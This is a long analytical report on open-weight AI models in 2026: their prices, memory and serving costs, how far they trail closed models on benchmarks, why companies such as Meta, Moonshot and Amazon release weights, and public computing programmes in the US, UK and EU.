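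It is harder to show that open models caused closed labs to charge less. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but better chips and competition among closed labs also lowered it. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta undercut its rivals with Muse Spark 1.1, then a closed model. Mark Zuckerberg said other labs had "very high margins". Meta can subsidise its models from advertising, so an ordinary price war could have had much the same effect as open models.

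Closed labs have kept growing despite the limit on prices. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The limit is weaker when a licence lets the developer take a share of every host's revenue. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies offered the model on OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepSeek raised its own prices in August, but its licence lets other hosts continue to charge less for the models it had already released.

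Widder and colleagues are right that a free download doesn't give anyone chips or the means to train the next model. But they understate its value to customers, who can use an open-weight model instead of a proprietary one for any task it does well enough.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in fast memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

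Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and then reduce the number of bits, a process called quantisation. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. The rounding loses some accuracy, but developers can limit the loss by training the model to work despite it, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory by the formula | Hardware that can hold it |
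|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 4 | 17.5 GB | A desktop computer |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 16 | 64 GB | One H100 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 4 | 408 GB | Two Mac Studios |
| Kimi K3, compressed by QuantTrio | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 | 875 GB | A server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | A server with newer Nvidia B300s |

The formula gives a minimum. Kimi K3's files are 1.56 terabytes because its 4-bit format stores extra numbers to scale each small group of weights, and some parts of the model remain at higher precision. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open needs 493 gigabytes in practice. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, and can need a lot of it when processing long documents.

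The Mac Studio is a small Apple desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. The largest version has 512 gigabytes, so two of them can hold Muse Spark Open with plenty to spare. When Meta announced this in October, nobody could yet buy the 512-gigabyte version. Apple had first planned to ship it late that month (Tsai, 2026, *Mac Studio 2026*), but Voorhees gives the end of the year, with no price. The 256-gigabyte version with two terabytes of storage costs over $11,000, so a pair of the larger machines will probably cost well over $22,000.

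That is expensive for a household but affordable for a small company, and it requires no special building. Apple's representatives said four Mac Studios could run from a single wall outlet. The kind of home computer that Stallman asked for in 1983 can now run a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the chip has to read every weight that takes part. Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few process any one token, so it uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights at a time. At 4 bits each, these occupy 21 gigabytes. One Mac Studio reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so it could produce at most

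1,200 ÷ 21 ≈ 57 tokens per second

if it had room for the model. Four machines that divide up the reading could in theory produce over 200. In Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), four of them managed just over 36, probably in large part because they had to exchange results constantly. That is faster than most people read. But a model working through a hard problem may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, which would take more than four and a half minutes.

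### Why a shared server is cheaper

Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes two stages in answering a prompt. The computer first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and mostly waits for weights to arrive from memory. The start-up EXO Labs used this difference by connecting a Mac Studio, which has fast memory, to a small Nvidia computer that is better at arithmetic. Together they ran a small model 2.8 times as fast.

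A server with many users can make much better use of the second stage. Once the chip has read a weight, it can apply it to the next token in dozens of conversations before it reads another. Take Olmo 3's 32 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, on an H100 that reads 3.35 terabytes a second:

- Reading all the weights takes 32 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 9.6 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic for one token takes two operations per weight, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this takes 0.16 milliseconds.

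The chip can therefore do the arithmetic for about 60 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. It produces about 105 tokens a second with one user and about 6,300 in total with 60. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $5.30 with one user and 9 cents with 60. The real savings are still large, but smaller than this because the chip must also store and read each user's conversation.

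A mixture of experts needs even more users. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so each expert handles one token in 56 on average. For each expert to process 60 tokens at once, the server would need more than 3,000 conversations in progress. Designs like this make very large models affordable to run, but they work best for companies with a great many customers.

A private machine is also idle most of the day. Four 256-gigabyte Mac Studios could hold Muse Spark Open and would cost at least $44,000. If they generated 36 tokens a second in a single conversation, running continuously for three years, the hardware would cost about $13 per million tokens. At two hours a day, that figure would rise to about $155, ten times what Moonshot charges for output from a model more than three times the size. Buying such a machine usually won't save money, but it may still be worthwhile for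 people who cannot let their data leave the building or who need a model that nobody can withdraw.

### A return to the 1960s?

In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, compared the present with computing around 1960. Models are expensive, so they run in central data centres, and users reach them over a network through machines that do little of the computing. When a large provider has an outage, everyone who relies on it becomes less productive at once. Karpathy thought personal computing might come again, and saw an early sign of it in the small models people were running on a Mac Mini, Apple's cheapest desktop.

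How soon this happens depends partly on how long a given level of ability takes to reach an affordable machine. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate relied on benchmarks, and developers may tune small models for benchmarks more than for ordinary work. Tsai quotes about 17 tokens a second for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B on a basic Mac mini with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit weights would not quite fit in that memory, so the machine presumably reads some of them from disk.

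The models that users can run themselves are still far behind the leaders at any one time. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best models that can run on different kinds of hardware. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below.

Someone who wants help with letters or simple programs does not need the best model, just as buyers of early personal computers did not need a mainframe. Karpathy's prediction is coming true quite fast for tasks like these, whose difficulty stays the same. A company that wants the best available model for programming or research will keep renting, because the best models are improving as fast as those that run on a home machine.

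The comparison with time-sharing is also imperfect because time-sharing only saved idle time, while users of a shared AI server also share the work of reading the weights. A private machine would therefore cost more per token even if its owner kept it busy all day. Cheaper chips would make this extra cost easier to bear, but GPU rental prices rose in 2026.

### Why teams abandon open models

Cost is only part of the reason companies stay with closed services. A 2026 survey of software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning use in a working product.

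Mozilla asked developers what made open models difficult, and 27 per cent named the cost of computing, 26 per cent security, privacy or legal compliance, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent the complexity of deployment. Only 17 per cent thought the models were not good enough. Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as those who had stayed, but were more likely to complain about the work of operating a model.

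Mozilla concludes that companies struggle to get open models into production because they lack tools, not because of the models' ability or a lack of money. Its figures by company size support the conclusion about money. Larger companies could afford more chips and were more successful with closed models, but they were no more successful with open ones. The conclusion about ability is less certain, because a team whose model is slightly too weak may spend months adjusting it and then blame the adjustment process. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, which gives it a reason to prefer missing tools to inferior models as the explanation.

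Running a downloaded model takes more continuing work than installing a program on a PC. A company that runs one on its own has to split it across chips, group users' requests, watch for failures and test each new version. A closed lab's price includes that work, and often the security certifications and health-privacy terms that a hospital or bank will ask for.

A company can avoid most of this by renting an open-weight model from a specialist provider. Meta lists seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A customer who dislikes one can move to another and keep using the same weights, much as PC buyers changed brands and kept their programs.

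## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and who supplies them

Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, but only Meta can decide to release the next version. Open-weight models stay useful for demanding work only if they keep up with the best closed models, which requires a few companies to keep publishing new weights. Analysts estimate that open models trail closed ones by anywhere from about two months to ten.

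### Counting the days

Analysts usually express the distance as time. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For Kimi K3.1 Pro the calculation goes as follows:

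1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337.
2. The first closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which dates from 1 September.
3. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.
4. By 3 December nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 now led the closed models with 368.

The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows daily until a better one appears, so a figure taken at release makes open models look closer than they usually are. But the 64-day figure, which measures how long the public waited for the weights, overstates how long Moonshot took to catch up. Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro through its API by 25 October, at most 54 days after Fable 5.1.

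Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days when it was released in 2024. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averages the lags on 18 benchmarks. Epoch AI also runs narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs.

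| Test | Date of result | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Intelligence Index, best open model | June 2026 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
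| Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Progress Index, best open model | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

Part of the difference comes from the subject. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) identifies programming as the one field where open models seem likely to stay close, because developers can train on public code and check answers automatically. An index that weights programming heavily will therefore show a short lag.

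Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed ones on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on tests with public questions, which developers can train on or closely imitate. The true gap on private tests may be somewhat smaller, because testers often send their questions to an independent host that promises not to keep them, and some hosts run open models with faults that lower the score.

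The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, 151.6 points, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. At the bottom of the range, K2.6 would be more than eight months behind GPT-5, and at the top it would have beaten nearly every closed model then on sale. Given that uncertainty, a change in the average gap from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew.

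Even a single index can score the same model inconsistently. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58. The firm's late-October ranking still had Opus at 58 but put K3.1 Pro at 46. The reason for the drop is unclear. By December, *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) put K3.1 Pro in the low 40s on version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, which is why Raschka preferred the Progress Index.

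Projections of the lag are even less reliable. Dborin, a founder of the inference company Doubleword, extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was hardly changing. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each technical era. OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched that model 8.5 months later with an update to R1. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But they had only three eras, and chose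 the starting models and benchmarks themselves. If they had started the agent era later, with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, its catch-up time would have been six months.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to everyday work. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but they and others at the research firm SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable. They attribute this to the better tools Anthropic has built around its model and to developers' ability to raise public scores by training on tasks much like the tests. In October, Lambert (2026) asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* why K3.1 Pro had met a mixed reaction despite its excellent scores.

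*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores, especially for users who constantly bring them new kinds of problems. It also suggests that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because a reputation for keeping up helps them attract investors and users.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time will finish

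0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

of such tasks, and one that manages 99 per cent will finish only 37 per cent. A test of single steps would show the two as nearly equal. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker than this.

The usual method also counts only models that the public can use. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues assume a delay of 114 days for a recent Claude generation, from the end of Mythos's training in mid-February to the release of Fable. Staff at a closed lab can therefore have models that are months further ahead of open ones than the public figures show. Open-weight developers also hold their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the lag, and outsiders rarely know either delay.

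### Why the lag is so short

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as K2.5, and that xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than K2.5, took some 86 times as much. Most observers would have expected the American labs' much greater compute to produce a larger and growing gap. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for both closed models as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain why the scores are so close.

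Lambert suggests that part of the answer may lie in the way ability rises with compute. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so a lab has to multiply its compute to gain a fixed number of points. A simple calculation shows how far this goes. If a leader has r times a follower's compute, and both increase their effective compute G-fold each year, the follower reaches the leader's level after

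L = log r ÷ log G

years. Effective compute grows when a lab uses more chips and when it gets more out of each one. Moonshot says that K3 turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. If labs also triple their training compute every year, G is 7.5. With r at 11, the lag would be about 14 months, well over twice the time K2.5 took to come within two points of GPT-5. Diminishing returns to compute do not seem to be enough, and other explanations have to make up the difference.

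Following takes less compute than leading. A lab that knows long reasoning or agents will work can skip many of the experiments that showed it, and experiments take most of a developer's research compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle in each era, in which one lab jumps ahead and others work out what it did and copy it. Distillation can speed up the copying, but Interconnects argued in July that K3 was too good for distillation to have contributed more than a little.

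Chinese labs also publish their methods and build on one another's. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which let a model handle long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, Moonshot was using a related design in K3.

Another explanation is that Chinese labs have had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert told them that a colleague at OpenAI might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s to work with. But this advantage shrinks as a lab gains users. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions.

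The cost of following seems the most important of these factors, because it would apply to any lab behind the frontier and fits the repeated pattern of catching up. Nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors, and tuning models to benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is.

In February 2026, Lambert thought the most likely outcome was a steady lag of six to nine months. After K3, he estimated the current gap at three to five months. The general indexes have since matched the later estimate, but the security result fits the earlier one. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert still expects the closed labs to pull ahead, because reinforcement learning increasingly depends on seeing how people use agents at work, and Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have those users. He also expected Chinese labs to run short of money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the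 effect three to nine months later. That forecast is too recent to judge. US limits on Chinese labs' access to chips could also lengthen the lag.

### The suppliers

The leading suppliers of open-weight models changed completely between 2023 and 2026. In Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models, all four entries for 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral, while all four for 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). DeepSeek and Alibaba were prominent in the years between.

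Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral mainly develop models. Alibaba, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have much larger businesses in cloud computing, retail, advertising or chips, and can afford to use a model to promote them.

American companies were releasing more open-weight models by the end of 2026. The start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling 2 Small in November. On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion weights. Ergo surprised Lambert and co-host Florian Brand because Amazon had closed its advanced AI lab in July. It became the best American open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure it was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

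### Why a company gives a model away

A company can gain from giving away one product if that makes people buy another, which economists call a complement. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and Amazon can rent out its servers and its own chips to them. Cheap models also weaken closed labs that might otherwise take most of the profit. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive also told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on Chinese ones.

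Lambert, who has visited several of the Chinese developers, thinks they always aimed to build the best model they could, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They published weights because they needed attention, users and feedback, particularly from programmers in the San Francisco area, which a closed Chinese service might not have attracted. Government policy later supported the practice. In July 2026, the week Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech in Shanghai. Within days Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed, said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

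These motives weaken when a model becomes good enough to sell. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. Whenever a customer uses another host, Moonshot loses a sale at a closed lab's price. Revenue-sharing licences recover some of that income, and Amazon chose one for Ergo. Lambert considers it crucial to find out whether these licences earn money, since that may determine whether the current wave of releases lasts.

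### Meta's changes of course

Meta has had most of these motives at one time or another. It launched Llama in February 2023 and published new versions for two years. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends a 2024 essay by Mark Zuckerberg as one of the clearest explanations of why. Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue because its business did not depend on selling access to models. Llama also gave Meta influence over what other developers built.

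Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta then spent heavily on a new lab, which produced Muse Spark in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first model without open weights. Outside Meta's own apps, only selected partners could use it, through a private API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more restricted than the paid models of Meta's competitors, although Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

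Four months later Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models distilled from Muse Spark. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models needed government help against Chinese ones. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, wrote that Meta probably also chose openness because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would distinguish it from them and give it a political argument. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed, for security and performance reasons according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

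The simplest explanation is that Meta publishes weights when it gains more from other people using a model than from selling it. It withheld the weights of the model meant to restore its position at the frontier, then released an open version once it had a better model. Meta may sincerely believe its political argument for open weights, but it still kept Muse Spark closed in April and Muse Wonder closed in October.

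### Who uses open-weight models

Estimates of how much people use open models depend heavily on which users the source counts. Open-weight models dominated OpenRouter's list of the most-used models in August 2026, but that list doesn't count usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Mozilla and SlashData survey covers a broader group and found open models slightly more widely used than closed ones. But it gives the same weight to someone who tried a small model once as to a company that runs its whole business on one.

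Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which mainly hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If OpenAI's volume grew at the tenfold annual rate that Epoch AI reported for overall demand, it would have reached about 50 trillion a day by August. SemiAnalysis sells research on the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has a commercial interest in the question, though not obviously in either answer.

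Text is also a poor measure of money. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared list prices for 358 models on OpenRouter and found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much. If open and closed models processed equal amounts of text at that ratio, the open ones would receive only

1 ÷ (1 + 5.6) ≈ 15 per cent

of the spending. The ratio comes from a catalogue in which a model that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one, so the real share could be quite different. But it helps to explain how open models can lead in tokens on OpenRouter while Anthropic's revenue keeps growing.

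Interconnects expects open models to gain most in repetitive automated work, where a company can test one model thoroughly and keep using it. It expects people who want an assistant for varied office tasks to stay with closed models.

### Depending on the next release

If Moonshot shut down, companies with copies of K3.1 Pro could keep using it. But they could not make a comparable successor, and the model would fall further behind the frontier as long as closed labs kept up their present pace.

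Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much users of open-weight models depend on Chinese suppliers. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. A user who could no longer get new Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind, at least at first. The gap might then grow, because American open-weight developers also learn from what Chinese labs publish.

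If one supplier stopped releasing open weights, others might replace it. Interconnects argues that some company or government will always be willing to train a model near the frontier, because training one costs little compared with serving it to millions of people. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies a training cost of about $8 million, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Experiments might raise the total to between $35 million and $80 million, before salaries and data. Many governments could pay this, and Amazon's return with Ergo shows that a new supplier can appear quickly. But K2.5 was behind the frontier when it came out, and K3 is much larger.

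Someone who downloads a model therefore gains lasting control over that version but almost none over later ones. Unlike Linux users, who could continue the work themselves if the leading developers lost interest, Llama users had to either wait for Meta to change its mind or switch to models from China.

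## Public computing power and models built entirely in the open

Universities trained most of the largest neural networks until the early 2010s but now train very few, so they offer few alternatives to people who do not want to depend on Meta or Moonshot for their next model. Several governments are buying chips for researchers, and a few public and non-profit groups have built models entirely in the open, publishing the weights, data and code.

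### How universities fell behind

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, with a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs. The result surprised nearly everyone, and AI researchers soon turned to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated the surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten of which were about AI. They used the other 47 to estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

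After the contest, the largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

This is good evidence that deep learning pushed less prestigious universities aside, but weaker evidence that they fell behind for lack of chips. Deep learning also raised the value of private data and of the few people who understood the method, and companies were hiring professors away. Ahmed and Wahed connect the change to computing by comparing the words in different groups' papers, which shows that big companies wrote more about deep learning but not why others wrote less. Elite universities had far fewer chips than the companies but gained nearly as much, partly by writing papers with company researchers.

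In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a database of 650 notable models and selected the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. Academic labs made about 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone made 81 per cent of them. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did.

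Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academics' share of papers fell in the subfields where computing mattered most. Across 25 subfields, a 10 per cent rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. This is a correlation, and they list several possible causes besides money, including that companies employ engineers who can keep a large cluster running and that many academics prefer questions that need less computing.

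Industry's growing share of research also means that outsiders see less of the work. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model, purely academic teams published their code 81 per cent of the time. The statistical estimate for a purely industrial team is about 49 per cent.

### The gap since then

In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models, and Epoch AI could not identify any from a university. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

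Some universities have far more. UT Austin (2025) says it has the most AI computing power in academia, with over 5,000 GPUs. Most of them belong to Horizon, a supercomputer that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs were working. But researchers will also use Horizon to simulate earthquakes, galaxies and viruses, so AI researchers will have only part of its capacity.

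How much the shortage harms research is less clear. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but the study found no strong link between computing and whether authors worked at a university or a company. A gap could still exist, because companies publish little about their biggest training runs, and academics who know they have only a few GPUs do not plan projects that need thousands. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language research, warns in its title against assuming that more computing brings more influence.

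### How public programmes share out chips

The United States began the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on supercomputers, many of which they already had, and more than 25 companies and non-profits contribute chips, cloud credits, models or software. The National Science Foundation announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give a million hours on H100 chips, enough to run 114 of them for a year.

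Researchers and teachers based in the US may apply. Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026), in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, describe the procedure:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of under three pages at any time.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round.
3. A committee with a member from every supplier matches successful proposals to machines, and may reduce the amount.
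4. The applicant hears within three months and gets access one to three weeks later.

The suppliers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a researcher who wants to criticise one of these companies may have to show that company the research proposal. Applicants who request only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners.

NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. The agency is now making NAIRR permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre.

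**United Kingdom.** The AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025. The government funds it, and researchers, small companies and public bodies use it free of charge. Its main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing an H100-generation GPU. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out three ways to apply, and ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a larger 2026 call for AI in science.

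| Route | Maximum GPU-hours | Period | Chips this would keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium companies | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator, for larger projects (closed in January 2026) | 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
| AI for science (closed in July 2026) | 1,400,000 | Up to 12 months | 160 |

A Gateway grant therefore provides about as many chips as the typical academic in the 2024 survey already had, though probably better ones. The final training of the bigger Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million H100-hours from start to finish. The largest grant would cover that, but none of the experiments that came before it.

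In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to make Cambridge's computing centre six times as powerful. A much larger machine, costing £750 million, will follow, with its first phase due to open in early 2028, according to the science ministry's notice *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026). Much of its hardware will specialise in inference, so it should be more useful to researchers for running and testing models than for training large ones.

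**European Union.** The EU and its member states have spent or committed €2.6 billion on 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups, smaller companies and researchers. They now want up to seven much bigger "gigafactories". *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary outline from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives minimum sizes in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Four medium sites would start with 25,000 each and grow to 75,000, and three large ones would start with 40,000 each and grow to 100,000.

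Private companies would build and own most of this. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects them to invest over €20 billion. Public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU will pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment through these purchases, and that member states must at least match that amount. The first phase has €1 billion of EU money, but another €4 billion depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted.

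The rest of the computing time is for sale, and the rules let American cloud companies become major customers. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, objects that a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies may need their business to survive. A data centre in Europe under European control would still be an alternative supplier, but building one does not ensure that European customers will use it.

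Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had received no bids for its AI gigafactories and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. EuroHPC JU later gave bidders for the medium sites until February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their contributions, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

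Some American states have their own public computing schemes. Utah's AI Factory is a $50 million, five-year partnership between the state, the University of Utah, a family foundation and the companies HPE and Nvidia. Its 264 Nvidia H200 GPUs are for researchers, teachers and businesses in the state.

### Public machines beside one company

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table compares this with the main public machines, counting an H200 or GH200 as one H100, a Blackwell GPU as about 2.5 and one of Dawn's Intel chips as about 0.85.

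| Public resource | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Utah AI Factory | 264 | 0.02% |
| NAIRR pilot, April 2024 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| UK AIRR (Isambard-AI and Dawn) | 6,300 | 0.4% |
| Horizon, US | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| JUPITER, Germany, the largest EU machine | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Seven EU gigafactories at full planned size | 600,000 | 34% |

The NAIRR figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It is out of date because 87.5 per cent of the total came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close in October 2024. Newer machines have joined NAIRR since, but nobody seems to have published a current total.

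The gigafactories are the only entry on the scale of a leading lab, and they do not exist yet. If public authorities pay for a third of the equipment and get a third of the computing time, public users would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably not before 2029. The UK plans to expand AIRR 20-fold by 2030, but OpenAI's compute grew by nearly the same factor in two years.

### Three models built in the open

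Ai2's Olmo 3 is one of three large fully open models from late 2025. Their developers got their chips in different ways.

Ai2 rented most of its chips privately, but in August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised it a combined $152 million for more open models, about half of it public money.

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in the centre's Alps machine. The developers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. If a site barred AI crawlers in 2025, they also removed its pages from the training text taken from older web archives. They released the training code, the programs that rebuild the dataset, and intermediate copies of the weights.

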